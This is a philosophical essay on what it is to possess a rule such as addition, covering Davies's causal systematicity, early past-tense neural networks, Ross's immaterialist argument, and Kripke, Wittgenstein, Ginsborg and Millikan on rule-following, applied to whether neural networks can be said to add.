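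An examiner could see such a pattern from her answers alone. If 199 wrong answers out of 10,000 are exactly the sums with 7 above 8 in some column, hardly anyone would put it down to chance. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) similarly warns against treating a neural network's behaviour as irrelevant to how it works inside, since edge cases and patterns of breakdown can indicate which method it uses.

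### What the answers must have in common

Patterns of loss can mislead, however. Martin Davies, who developed Evans's account, imagined a speaker who stores the hundred-sentence language as a plain list in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive, one supplied along the rows and the other down the columns. If the supply to one row fails, she loses all ten sentences containing a particular name. She would lose the same ten if she had a separate state for each word and lost the one for that name, but she has only the list, and nothing in her represents what the name means.

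Davies therefore proposed looking at how a speaker revises what she knows. To apply this to sums, suppose a teacher wrongly convinces a learner that 57 + 68 = 126, because 7 and 8 make 16. If she works from digit sums, she will change her answers to all 199 sums with a 7 above an 8. If she stores every sum separately, she will change only the answer she was told about. This is true however blood reaches her memory cells, because the change spreads through the information she uses, and the nutrients in blood carry none.

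Revision can also separate theories that are more alike than the list and the 21 axioms. One can build the rule of combination into each predicate's axiom, so that the axiom for *F* says that *F* followed by any name is true if the person named is bald. This leaves 20 axioms, and Davies asked in the title of a 1987 paper whether a five per cent difference can matter. It can if a speaker changes her mind about what putting a predicate before a name means, for example by deciding it describes how somebody used to be. She can revise all 100 sentences with one change if the rule of combination is a separate axiom, but needs ten changes if it is built into the predicates.

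Davies's general condition, as Budding (2025) explains it in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies to a set of inputs and outputs with something in common, such as all the sums with 7 above 8. A system is causally systematic with respect to that pattern if one of its components, a "causal common factor", helps produce all those outputs. Davies also required that the inputs and outputs mean something, and that inputs of the same kind share a physical property that engages the common factor. For these sums, the property could be having a mark shaped like a 7 above a mark shaped like an 8.

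The blog post on tacit knowledge doubts that revision solves the problem of the nutrients. It objects that another misleading arrangement might also produce the right pattern of revision, since Davies has not fully explained what makes a causal process informational. This worry is fair, but an arrangement that passed on every correction to the sum of 7 and 8 to exactly the right 199 answers, and did the same for the other 99 digit sums, would do the job of a table of digit sums, and it is hard to say what it would lack.

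In the 1980s Christopher Peacocke suggested a level of detail for such a description, between two that the vision scientist David Marr had distinguished. Marr's top level specifies which function a system computes, and the next level down gives its algorithm, the exact steps it takes. Peacocke's level, which he called level 1.5, specifies the information that the algorithm draws on. A learner who adds the tens first and corrects herself afterwards takes different steps from one who starts with the units, but both can draw on the same 100 digit sums. If they do, and both forget the sum for 7 above 8, they will be unable to do the same 199 sums. Someone who adds by counting up on an abacus computes the same function from different information. Peacocke's level suits Chomsky's idea of competence, because Chomsky meant competence to be more than a list of correct sentences but less than a procedure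 for producing them.

Wright thought that all this could be true without anyone having tacit knowledge of meanings. According to the post, he argued that the causal structure in the speaker might only show that she is sensitive to the shapes and arrangement of words. A theorist could describe that structure without mentioning John or baldness, and separately add whatever was needed to connect it with meaning. In the arithmetical case, something in the learner responds to a 7 above an 8 by writing 5 and carrying 1. We could describe all 100 of these responses as replacing marks with other marks, without mentioning numbers. Alexander Miller answers that if a theory must deliver the right meanings to be acceptable, it is a theory of meaning whatever terms it uses. That seems reasonable for choosing among theories. But we are the ones who require the theory to get the sums right, so Wright can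 still ask what makes the learner's state about numbers.

### Past tenses in a network

The first well-known neural network to raise these questions learned to form the past tense of English verbs. Regular verbs add *-ed*, as in *walked*, and children extend the pattern to verbs they have never heard in the past tense. Linguists took this as a clear case of an internal rule. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland set out to show that a network could extend the pattern without such a rule.

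Their network received the sound of a verb and produced the sound of its past tense. It had 460 input units and 460 output units, each standing for a feature of a short stretch of sound, with an adjustable connection from every input to every output. They first trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, such as *come* and *go*. Then they added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular. They tested it on 86 rarer verbs outside the training set, 72 regular and 14 irregular.

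Rumelhart and McClelland's network first learned the ten common verbs. When the regular verbs were added, it began to treat some irregular verbs as regular, moving from *came* towards *comed* before it recovered. Many children go through a similar phase. The network produced about 92% of the correct sound features for unseen regular verbs and 84% for unseen irregular ones. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a rule can describe what children do even if no rule is written in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

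In a 1988 criticism, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed out that predicting a word's features is not the same as producing the word. When the network had to produce whole words, it failed on about a third of the unseen regular verbs. It gave no answer for *jump* and *pump*, and its past tense of *mail* was *membled*. A person who has the rule can add *-ed* to any verb, however unfamiliar, and *jump* is an ordinary one. Pinker and Prince also attributed the network's childlike phase to its training schedule, because the proportion of regular verbs had risen suddenly from 2 in 10 to 336 in 420, and children experience no such change. And since the network received only sounds, it had to give *ring* and *wring* the same past tense, though English has *rang* and *wrung*.

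All the verbs passed through the same connections, so the network's answers had causes in common, but no separate part of it carried out the rule "add *-ed*". Each connection contributed to the answers for many verbs, to different degrees, and a new verb's ending depended on which trained verbs it sounded like, much as in the exemplar models. Under Davies's condition this sharing is not enough, because the common cause has to match the pattern that the rule describes, which here covers regular verbs of every sound.

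*A Précis of Language Models are not Models of Language* (Veres, 2022) recounts Pinker and Prince's distinction between two kinds of successful network. In an *implementational* network, groups of units carry out the steps of a rule-based theory, so the network is a way of building the rule. In an *eliminative* network, nobody can match the parts to such steps. Veres's example of an implementational network learned strings of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, using certain units as counters. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* outlines a common view among supporters of networks, that linguists' rules describe an idealised part of what a network does without explaining it. The network would then only fit the rules, in Quine's sense.

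Later researchers removed many of the 1986 model's faults by adding layers, coding sounds better and introducing verbs more gradually. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell reported that a network that reads a verb and writes its past tense one sound at a time got nearly all unseen regular verbs right, so the complaint that networks can't handle such verbs no longer holds. A year later Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater found that networks of this kind were a less convincing match for people's choices about invented verbs, and that the match varied with the random weights at the start of training. High accuracy on unseen regular verbs doesn't show whether such a network contains anything like the rule "add *-ed*".

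Veres thinks success of this kind is disappointing either way. If language models have learned grammatical rules, they only implement a theory linguists already had. If they imitate rule-governed behaviour without the rules, we learn nothing from them about why some strings are grammatical. Linguists may therefore have reason to be unimpressed, but we still need to know which of the two is true to know whether the model has the rule.

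### Which rule the cause amounts to

A common cause can help to choose between rules that fit the same behaviour. Budding gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its answers may fit both the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and the rule that slitted pupils do. Showing it a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils would reveal which rule describes its behaviour, but not what causes that behaviour. We would learn the cause if altering the part of the network that responds to ears changed its answers about all the pictures, and altering the part that responds to pupils did not.

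Looking inside the adder would also rule out the version of quaddition that changes at 57, if we found no extra part that makes the change. But a common cause for her answers doesn't by itself show that she has a rule. Every answer a pocket calculator gives depends on its battery, and nobody would call the battery its grasp of addition. If the battery runs down, all the answers disappear, whereas a change to the entry for 7 above 8 changes particular answers in a particular way. Davies needs his restriction to patterns, and to changes in information, to exclude the battery.

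The restriction does not help with Smith, who never carries. His answers have a common cause as orderly as the adder's, and if someone corrects one of his digit sums, he will change his answers systematically. By Davies's condition, as on the simplest dispositional view, he has the rule for addition without carrying. To say that he is trying to add and failing, we would have to count the missing carry as a fault, as Chomsky counts fatigue. Both are facts about what goes on inside a person, and nothing in the causes themselves assigns one to performance and the other to competence. Kripke made this objection to Chomsky in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, arguing that we must already understand what it is to follow a rule before we can understand competence. Chomsky replied a few years later that we credit people with rules as part of the best overall theory of their minds, and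 that such theories are no worse off than others in science. This is a good defence of crediting people with rules, but if two theories describe the same causes and disagree only about which are faults, it is hard to see what evidence would favour either.

What counts as *one* cause also depends on the level of description. The entry for 7 above 8 may be a single item in one description of how the adder works and a great many brain cells in a more detailed one. Williams and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and that the best division depends on what a researcher wants to explain or control. Davies can accept this because his condition is already relative to a pattern. But it means that "she has one state behind all her sums" is true only at a suitable level of description. At the level of digit sums, she has 101 states, counting the carrying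 step.

### Having part of a rule

A learner can have some parts of the rule for addition and lack others. If she can carry but knows only 90 of the 100 digit sums, she will get 90 × 90 = 8,100 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 right. Strictly, a rule must fix the answer for every case, and hers does not, so she has most of the parts of the rule rather than a weak version of all of it. We would ordinarily say that she can nearly add, and this seems true as long as we can say which parts she has.

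A system can also have a rule partly if each common cause serves most of the cases it should and a few that it shouldn't. This kind of partial possession matters more for networks. Davies doubted that the neural networks of his day could meet his conditions. They spread each item over many units, and the pattern for "coffee" differs between "a cup of coffee" and "drinking coffee", so there may be no shared property to engage a common factor. Budding replies that in a language model the patterns need not be identical. Words and phrases with similar meanings get similar strings of numbers, which may be enough to send them through the same processing.

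Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues adjusted the weights in one layer of a language model so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then usually gave the new location when they reworded the question, as it should if the answers had a common cause, and its answers about unrelated facts usually stayed the same. But some rewordings did not get the new answer and some unrelated answers changed, perhaps because the same units take part in several facts. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other places worked about as well, so a successful edit does not show where the model had stored the fact. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. It also concerns one fact with many wordings, which is much smaller than a rule with unlimited cases. Other researchers have since traced circuits for arithmetic inside trained networks.

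If possession comes in degrees, we can't read the degree from a test score. A learner who has lost only the entry for 7 above 8 gets 9,801 of the 10,000 sums right, and so does a learner who has memorised 9,801 of them and knows nothing else. Given pairs of random hundred-digit numbers, the first learner will still add about 37% of them correctly, because that is how often no column has 7 above 8, while the second won't be able to add any. The first learner needs only one lesson to learn everything she lacks. The second has 199 more sums to learn, and will still be unable to add 100 and 1 after learning them.

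## The view that only an immaterial mind grasps a rule

A brain or a machine could have a store of digit sums, a carrying step and a set of dispositions. Kripke argued that nothing of this kind makes it true that the adder means addition and not quus, and his sceptic concluded that nothing at all does. James Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, used Kripke's example to argue instead that machines cannot add, and that since people can, there must be more to people than to machines.

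His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some thinking has one definite form in a single case.
2. No physical process has one definite form in a single case.
3. So some thinking is not wholly physical.

Ross uses "form" to mean something that fixes the right outcome for every case it covers. His examples include squaring, adding and *modus ponens*, the inference from "if *p*, then *q*" and "*p*" to "*q*". A process has one definite form if it has that form and no rival that would give different outcomes in other cases. Even if we could predict everything a calculator does, Ross would still deny that it has one definite form. The word "wholly" matters because he allows that people may be unable to think without a body, just as they can't gesture without moving.

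### The whole function in one sum

Ross thinks that being an adder explains the range of answers someone would give, though it is natural to suppose that the range of answers makes her an adder. When she adds 11 and 11, she is doing something that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22 and she had made no mistake. The whole function is present in that one act. The array of inputs and outputs is only "the logical tail of the comet", which follows from what the function is and does not make it what it is.

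Ross's main reason comes from logic. An argument is valid if no argument of the same form could lead from true premises to a false conclusion. So when someone reasons by *modus ponens* about tomorrow's rain, the validity of her reasoning depends on what that form would yield in every other case. Ross thinks her reasoning would not be valid if it were equally an instance of an unreliable form that happened to give the same conclusion. He adds in a footnote that valid reasoning also fits some invalid patterns, such as "*P*, therefore *C*", but must definitely have at least one valid form.

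This account easily handles two of the problems that troubled dispositionalists. Sums too long for anyone to finish are no objection, because Ross regards the size of the numbers as external to what the adder is doing, like his own inability to do *modus ponens* in Portuguese. Mistakes are no objection either, because the form fixes the right outcome even when the adder gets it wrong, so Smith, who never carries, may still be adding, though badly.

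But Ross sets a high standard for adding. He takes it to be a form of understanding, so he contrasts it with guessing, estimating, and following a routine or algorithm. By this standard, a child who works down the columns as she was taught, without understanding why the method works, apparently does not add either.

### Turning Kripke round

Ross supports the second premise with versions of quus that differ from addition only after the machine's lifetime. One of his functions gives *x* + *y* if *y* is less than 10^40 years and *x* + *y* + 1 otherwise. Everything an ordinary adding machine ever does will fit both this function and addition. Running the machine for ever would not necessarily help, because it might receive only even numbers, and some functions match addition for even numbers but not for odd ones. The machine also could not do every possible sum, since it cannot do everything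 it does and also everything it might have done instead. Ross says that even a minute description of its workings would not help.

Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about whether a machine adds, or about whether a person does. Ross replies that adding excludes doing anything incompatible with adding. If nothing about the machine excludes the rival functions, it is a fact that the machine does not add. It "adds the way puppets walk". We use the same verb because the results match, but Ross thinks the machine only simulates addition. He compares it to a flight simulator, which really trains pilots although they have not flown.

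People, on the other hand, do add, and Ross thinks we can be certain of this. Kripke had asked how we could tell which program a human being runs if we regard them as a concrete physical object. Ross says Kripke should have concluded that a merely physical human being would run no program. Since people do add, Ross concludes that they are not merely physical.

A materialist could accept the second premise and say that people only simulate addition too. Ross calls the consequences of this "astronomical", and Feser (2013) spells them out in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*. He finds it wildly implausible that nobody has ever added. Mathematics and logic, on which the natural sciences depend, would be hard to explain. None of our arguments would really be valid, including the materialist's own. And anyone who denies that people add must understand what adding is, which already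 requires a thought with a definite form.

### Concepts and mental images

Kripke directed his argument at minds as well as machines. He held that no sensation, mental picture or sentence said silently to oneself could make it true that a person adding numbers means plus. On this argument, an immaterial mind seems no better able than a brain to grasp a rule.

Feser answers with a distinction from the Aristotelian tradition. Aristotle and Aquinas counted sensation and imagination as bodily, and only the intellect, which grasps concepts, as immaterial. Ross can therefore agree with Kripke about sensations and pictures. Concepts are more exact than pictures. Almost nobody can picture 5,000,000 trees differently from 4,999,999, but we understand both numbers and know they differ. Concepts are also more general, because any picture of a circle has a particular size, but the concept applies to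 circles of every size. Feser says a circular pattern of activity in the brain would have the same limits as a circle drawn in ink.

Kripke considered the suggestion that meaning addition is a basic mental state, which we can't explain in terms of anything else. He called this desperate, and asked how a finite state in a finite mind could rule out a quus-like interpretation. Feser replies that the question assumes a gap between the state and its meaning. Words do have such a gap, since "plus" could have meant something else. But he holds that a concept is what scholastic logicians called a formal sign, which has no nature apart from meaning what it means. He argues that some signs must be like this, because if every sign got its meaning from others, as words do in a dictionary, we would never reach a meaning.

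This is a reasonable answer to the charge of desperation, since philosophers had the idea of a formal sign long before Kripke. But the dictionary argument shows at most that something has its meaning without getting it from another sign, not that the thing is immaterial. If we allow that no other facts explain some facts about meaning, a materialist can ask why those could not be facts about a brain.

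### Dillard on the physical facts

In the first of two papers on this kind of question, *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011), Peter Dillard points to logic gates, the small circuits from which engineers build computers. An and-gate switches on only when both inputs are on, and an or-gate when at least one is. The two gates seem to differ physically in a definite way. Feser replies that we cannot tell from a circuit's physical properties whether it is a working and-gate or a faulty gate of some other kind, because this depends on what its designer intended.

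A blog post, *More on the Ross/Feser argument* (2013), objects that Ross never says that a designer's intentions can settle what a device does. That idea seems to be in tension with Ross's claim that the machine never adds, because it would give the machine a definite function, though one borrowed from its designer. The two positions are compatible only if having a borrowed function counts as simulating. The post also remarks that physics will trivially fail to fix a device's function if we may not analyse the device's structure. Ross allows such an analysis but denies that it could ever be enough.

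Dillard also objected that Ross had shown only that we can't *know* from physical evidence which function someone is computing. Feser replies that this misses the point, because Kripke and Ross both say explicitly that their claim is about the facts, not our knowledge of them. They do, but Ross's examples don't establish that claim. The complete physical facts about a calculator include how it would respond to keys that nobody ever presses, so it doesn't matter that its actual outputs are finite in number. But those facts may not settle whether a given response would be a fault. The second premise therefore depends mostly on Kripke's point about breakdowns. Ross himself calls the functions that diverge after the machine's lifetime only an illustration.

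*Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought* (Feser, 2017) replies to Dillard's second paper (2014). Dillard compares mitosis, ordinary cell division, with "schmitosis", which is the same for an enormous number of divisions and then produces entirely different chromosomes. The lower-level physical facts are consistent with both, yet cells undergo mitosis, and nobody thinks that makes them immaterial. Dillard suggests that mitosis is physical even though we can't reduce it to lower-level facts, and that thinking may be physical in the same way.

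Feser accepts Dillard's point about mitosis, at least for the sake of argument, but says the comparison fails because cell division has no meaning. This reply does not fit Ross's argument very well, because Ross applies his second premise to falling bodies, which have no meaning either. Another reply is available to Ross, who accepts that nature contains definite structures, such as benzene rings, but says that their descriptions include the kind of matter they are made of. Addition is not tied to any kind of matter, since gears and electronic circuits both produce sums. That is a good reason not to identify addition in general with one kind of physical process, but it leaves open whether each particular act of adding is a physical process of some kind.

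Dillard also suggests that a materialist could give up the first premise and accept a more modest account of meaning, based on W. V. Quine's work. On this account, we may say that someone means addition as long as her use of "plus" doesn't strike other speakers as bizarre. Feser gives good examples against treating valid reasoning this way. Students find the argument "Either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue; 2 + 2 is not 5; therefore the sky is blue" very odd, although it is valid. They tend to accept "If it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; therefore it is raining", which is invalid.

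### Hilda

The physicist Robert Oerter, who debated the argument with Feser on their blogs in 2013, objected that it applies equally to people. He imagined a woman called Hilda who can add. If Ross's reasoning shows that a computer can't add, Oerter argued, it also shows that Hilda can't. He concluded that Ross contradicts himself, because Ross says that people can add.

Feser answers that the conclusion "cannot add" follows only for something purely physical. Both sides agree that computers are purely physical, but they disagree about whether Hilda is. He argues that because machines are purely physical, they do no formal thinking, his term for thinking such as adding or using *modus ponens*. He adds that people do engage in formal thinking, and concludes that they are not purely physical.

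Feser is right that there is no contradiction. But Hilda is still a useful example, because she and the computer give us the same sort of outward evidence. Each answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. We conclude that she has an immaterial part because we start by granting that she engages in formal thinking. If we granted the same to the computer, Ross's premises would imply that it had an immaterial part too. He avoids this result by assuming instead that the computer is purely physical. We therefore can't use the argument to decide which assumption to start from for a given adder.

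Dillard (2014) raises the related worry that if thoughts are immaterial and we observe only other people's bodies, it seems we can never know what they are thinking. Feser replies that this is the old problem of other minds, which materialists also face. That is fair, but most people answer it by relying on how alike human beings are, which doesn't help with a machine.

### Does adding need an exact form?

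Robert Pasnau accused Aquinas of confusing what a thought is about with what the thought itself is like. A thought about a red sports car is not itself red, and a thought about something universal and immaterial might likewise be a material event. Pasnau did not make this charge against Ross, but others have.

Feser replies that neither Aquinas nor Ross argues so crudely. On his reading, they argue that the objects of thought have a feature that only immaterial things can have, and that thoughts have it too. The feature is universality for Aquinas and having one definite form for Ross. This argument is valid, but "definite" could mean two things. Addition is definite because it has exactly one answer for each pair of numbers, while a thought is definite if it is about addition and nothing else. A thought might be definite in the second sense without itself fixing any answers, just as a name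 can refer to exactly one city without having any streets.

Ross is less open to this objection than he may seem, because adding is something a person does and not only something she thinks about. He appeals to valid reasoning to argue that the act itself must have a form. Dillard replies that whether one sentence follows from others in a formal language does not depend on anyone's thinking. Feser accepts that there could be such facts about sentences, but says Ross is asking whether anyone's thinking ever conforms to *modus ponens* rather than to some invalid form.

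In a guest post on Oerter's blog, Richard Wein questions whether thinking needs "pure forms". He thinks unconscious physical processes could produce all the writing, speech and conscious thought we observe when somebody squares a number. If so, he sees no reason to suppose that anything more is going on. Ross would call the result simulated squaring, but Wein says this only renames squaring without a pure form. He also sees nothing strange in a calculator that realises two functions at once, since "realises" need only mean that it gives the right answers for both. A calculator does this for addition and quus if the two differ only beyond the largest number it can represent.

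This seems to be the most damaging objection. We may be as certain as Ross says that people add, but that certainty does not extend to his theory that each act of adding settles every possible sum by itself. Someone can reject the theory and still say that people add, and so avoid the absurd consequences of denying that they do. However, Wein does not explain what makes the adder's word "plus" stand for addition and not for some version of quus, a question Ross at least tries to answer.

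### Further than Aquinas

Some of what Ross says about human knowledge is close to Aquinas, who called the intellect's power unlimited. In a footnote, Ross writes that our capacity for understanding is infinite in a "selective" way, not a "successive" one. Nobody could get through all the theorems of arithmetic, but there is none we are in principle unable to understand.

Ross later reworked the paper as a chapter of his book *Thought and World* (2008), also called *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*. There he expanded an argument from counting that he had sketched in the same footnote. He supposes that a person can have at most 2 × 10^240 brain states. There are more simple truths of arithmetic than that, so if each one needed its own brain state, an accountant who did enough sums might run out of states and be unable to understand a new sum. At one sum a second, he would do only about three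 billion in a century, but Ross says the point holds even if no one ever runs out. Someone adding on paper avoids the problem by reusing the same 200 responses in different orders. Ross would say that a state used in many thoughts is not identical with any one of them. A materialist can agree, and identify each thought with a whole series of states.

Aquinas and Ross differ over how exact our grasp of a rule must be. For Aquinas, someone who adds knows the sums she has never considered only "confusedly", through their principles. Ross needs her act of adding to exclude every function that differs from addition, even one that differs in a single sum that nobody will ever consider. This does not contradict Aquinas, because her act could settle the answer to that sum without giving her any knowledge of it. But Aquinas does not claim in his article on the infinite that her act settles such answers,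 and knowledge that does not distinguish one unconsidered sum from another seems a poor basis for that claim. He also does not claim there that no material process could have a definite function.

### What follows for networks

In the chapter, Ross discusses Garry Kasparov's 1996 and 1997 matches against IBM's chess computer. He says that only Kasparov was playing chess and that the computer was a chess simulator. In his view, even if such machines came to win faster and more reliably than any human, that would not show that they were playing chess.

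The same goes for a neural network that adds. Suppose it gets every sum right at every length anyone tries. Suppose too that researchers find inside it a single table of the 100 single-digit sums and a single carrying step, and that altering an entry in the table changes exactly the answers it should. If Ross is right, they have found a very good simulation of addition, and no further discovery about the network's performance or weights could show that it was anything more. Failures would not support his view either, since on that view a network that couldn't add long numbers would lack the rule for the same reason as one that could.

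Ross's conclusion has the advantage of not depending on the current state of the technology. A critic who says that a network lacks the rule because it fails on long sums has to give up the claim if the next network succeeds, but Ross never has to. The fact that no experiment could refute his argument is not an objection to it, because the same is true of a proof in geometry, and we assess both by their premises and reasoning.

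Ross's conclusion has the drawback of treating all networks alike. On his view, a network that has stored 10,000 sums separately merely simulates addition, and so does one that adds digit by digit and carries. Yet only the second could add hundred-digit numbers, and whether a network can do so is much of what people want to know when they ask whether it has learned to add. Ross could accept the distinction as one between two kinds of simulation, but researchers would then have to investigate it exactly as they would without his argument.

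Feser's appeal to designers also becomes less helpful with networks. The designers of a pocket calculator intended it to add and planned each circuit for that purpose. The engineers who train a network on sums may intend it to add, but they do not plan the steps by which it gets its answers. A language model trained to continue text may learn some arithmetic without anyone having intended it to compute any particular function of two numbers. If such a model gave 5 for 68 + 57, there might be no plan by which to judge whether that was a fault.

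## Rule possession as answering to a standard

An answer is wrong only if it fails to meet some standard. Some philosophers think that to have a rule is to be subject to such a standard, so that an answer can seem right to the learner and still be wrong. If seeming right were the same as being right, every answer the learner felt sure of would be correct, and calling them correct would be pointless. Smith, who never carries when he adds, is sure that 19 + 19 makes 28. We can't tell from his dispositions or the causes of his answers that this is a mistake, because both fit addition without carrying.

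### The pupil who writes 1004

Kripke based his sceptical argument on the work of the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose own example is simpler. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagines a pupil who has learned to write series of numbers in response to orders such as "+1" and "+2", and has done well with numbers up to 1000 (section 185). Told to continue "+2" beyond 1000, he writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says that he thought that was what he was meant to do, and that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples would not help. What comes naturally to him is what we would do if told to make the step bigger by 2 after every thousand, going up in twos as far as 1000, then in fours as far as 2000, then in sixes.

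The teacher may reply that he meant the pupil to write 1002. But did he also mean him to write 100036 after 100034, and so on for infinitely many numbers? Wittgenstein lets the teacher say that he already knew 1002 should come next. This means that he would have answered 1002 if asked, much as someone might say he would have jumped in if a friend had fallen into the water. In Audi's terms, the teacher had a disposition to believe that 1002 should come next.

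For Wittgenstein, a formula determines the steps only in the ordinary sense that people trained to use it all write the same number at the same point. In section 188 he rejects the tempting idea that when the teacher meant the order, his mind flew ahead and took all the steps before the pupil wrote anything. That would give the teacher a grasp of every case at once, which Aquinas reserved for God.

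Wittgenstein sets out a paradox about rules, and his answer to it, in sections 198 to 202 of the *Philosophical Investigations*. If a rule guides us only through an interpretation, any number a pupil writes when continuing a series accords with the rule on one interpretation and conflicts with it on another, so there is neither accord nor conflict. Interpreting the interpretation doesn't help, because the new one needs interpreting too. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that we see it in what people call following the rule, or going against it, in actual cases. A signpost guides travellers because there is a custom of using signposts. Following a rule is likewise a practice, and thinking that one is following a rule is not the same as following it.

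### What a community will say

Kripke takes "practice" to mean the practice of a community. He concedes to the sceptic that no fact about the adder makes it true that she means addition, and asks instead when other people are entitled to say that she does. His answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the sceptical solution, is that they may say so if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on simple sums. Her wrong answers must also usually look like slips in a procedure similar to theirs, rather than bizarre answers like 5 for 68 + 57. Such statements are useful because someone buying five apples needs to know which grocers count as he does.

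On Kripke's account, people give answers, correct one another and stop trusting anyone whose answers deviate too much, and no deeper fact underlies this practice. He denies that the correct answer is whatever the community is disposed to give. That view would be dispositionalism again, applied to a group.

The solution works well for Smith. His neighbours can see that he does everything as they do except carry, so they can say he means addition and is bad at it. Kripke says that if we think of Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, as following rules, we are taking him into our community and applying our criteria to him. People could do the same with a network that adds, though whether they did would depend largely on whether its mistakes looked like forgotten carries or like the answer 5 in Kripke's example.

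The main objection is that the solution relies on the kind of fact that the sceptic denies. If sentences about meaning have a use, there must be right and wrong occasions for uttering them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a composer, Glenn, who says "Let's write a fugue!" We would normally think that he says this correctly if he plans to write a fugue. But his past use also fits the hypothesis that, after a certain date, he says it correctly if he plans to write a novel. Some fact about Glenn or his community must rule that out, and the same applies to the sentence "she means addition". A defender of Kripke can reply that people simply do agree about when to use such sentences, but so far they have agreed only about finitely many cases.

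### McDowell on understanding without interpretation

John McDowell thinks Kripke should have rejected the assumption behind the paradox instead of accepting the paradox. The assumption is that whatever is in someone's mind is like a mark on paper, which could mean anything, and so needs interpreting before anything can accord or conflict with it. McDowell holds that the adder's understanding of "plus" already has the content *plus*, so 125 accords with it and 5 does not. He doesn't try to explain this in terms that leave meaning out, and he thinks it is a mistake to demand such an explanation. On his view, people who have learned to count in twos can tell that someone else is doing so, but there is no reason to expect an observer outside the practice to work it out from sounds and movements.

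Boghossian raises a difficulty about how anyone applies a rule, even one with a definite content. On the natural account, the pupil infers from the rule "add two" and the last number, 1000, that the next is 1002. But making an inference is itself following a rule, so the pupil would need another inference to apply that one, and so on without end. Alexander Miller, drawing on McDowell, replies that someone trained in a practice applies its rules without any intermediate step.

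This seems a fair reply to the regress, and McDowell's view has the advantage of leaving our ordinary beliefs about the adder alone. But it helps little with an unfamiliar learner. We already count the adder as a participant in the practice of adding, but if we are unsure whether a network is one, McDowell offers no test we could apply from outside, because he thinks none is possible. Claudine Verheggen also rejects attempts to reduce meaning to something simpler, but she says more about what it requires. She argues that a speaker must be aware that she could be mistaken, and that this awareness comes only from exchanges with another person about a world they share.

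### Ginsborg on going on

The person writing 1004 in Wittgenstein's example is still learning, and Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, thinks that Kripke and McDowell both overlook the importance of this. Earlier in Wittgenstein's book, the pupil copies numerals, writes 0 to 9 in order, and continues to larger numbers, all before his teacher introduces an expression such as "+1", so he can't have been applying his understanding of such an expression. He probably didn't have the rule without the words either, since children come to grasp "add two" partly by writing out such series. They must therefore be able to go on correctly before they have the rule.

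Ginsborg concludes that a step can be appropriate given the earlier steps, without any rule that makes it appropriate. A child drawing a dash, two dots, a dash, two dots and another dash can recognise that two dots come next. In the same way, 1002 fits what the pupil has already written and 1004 does not. She calls this appropriateness primitive normativity, because she does not analyse it as agreement with a rule. It gives her a direct answer to the sceptic, who assumes that the adder should say 125 only if she previously meant addition. Ginsborg would say that 125 fits the adder's earlier answers, whatever the adder meant by "plus".

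Ginsborg rejects the objection that the child is following a rule after all, namely "do the same as before". She replies that children learn the word "same" by going on from examples, and that learning it this way requires a sense of the appropriate next step. Someone writing 1, 3, 5, 7 may also have no doubt that 9 comes next while wondering whether he is doing the same thing each time.

The pupil who writes 1004 is a problem for this account, because he too thinks he is going on appropriately. Ginsborg says he is wrong because 1004 does not fit his earlier numbers, but she has nothing more basic to cite in support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she holds that the correct uses of an expression are those a speaker is disposed to regard as appropriate. In that case 1004 seems correct for what the pupil means by "+2", and the account again faces the problems of dispositionalism.

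Ginsborg also says that grasping a rule takes more than a neural mechanism that produces the right pattern. A language model that gives 1002 the highest score after 998 and 1000 is disposed to continue the series. She would ask whether it also takes 1002 to be the right thing to write. She is willing to say something similar of a baby who claps when an adult claps. It is hard to know what would count as evidence for this in a network, since the high score is only the disposition to continue the series.

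### Millikan's hoverflies

Ruth Millikan looks for the standard in biology. A heart that stops pumping has failed at something, since hearts exist today partly because they pumped blood in the past. Hearts also make a noise, but a silent heart would not have failed at anything, because the noise did not help hearts to survive. Millikan (1990) argues in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* that people's purposes, including the purpose of following a rule, are ultimately biological purposes of this kind.

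Her main example is the male hoverfly, which intercepts passing females by turning and accelerating in a straight line. Biologists found that the angle of his turn follows a formula:

turn = angle of the target's image from the centre of his eye − 1/10 of the image's speed in degrees per second ± 180°.

If the image is at 60 degrees and moving at 100 degrees per second, the formula gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so the male hoverfly turns 130 degrees in the opposite direction. He surely does not calculate this, but his ancestors caught females because their turns fitted the formula, so Millikan says fitting it is one of his biological purposes. The standard still applies to a blind hoverfly, even though he has no disposition to make these turns.

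Suppose that no female has ever produced an image moving at between 500 and 510 degrees per second in a particular direction. Every successful chase then also fits a "quoverfly" rule, which differs from the original rule only in requiring the male to do nothing at those speeds. Millikan denies that he has the purpose of following the quoverfly rule, because the exception plays no part in explaining his ancestors' success. Similarly, a red coat with a fur lining keeps its owner warm because it has the lining, not because it has the lining and is red. She holds that this would be true even if all normal hoverflies had a blind spot at exactly those speeds. The quoverfly rule would then fit everything they were disposed to do, but they would be failing to follow the original rule at those speeds.

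This improves on dispositionalism because it allows a whole species to be disposed to make a mistake. But Millikan assumes that the quoverfly rule really is the more complicated one, with an exception added. She admits this, and says the assumption depends on a distinction between natural and artificial properties. Lewis needed a similar distinction to prefer addition to quaddition, and Boghossian doubted that it extended to functions on numbers.

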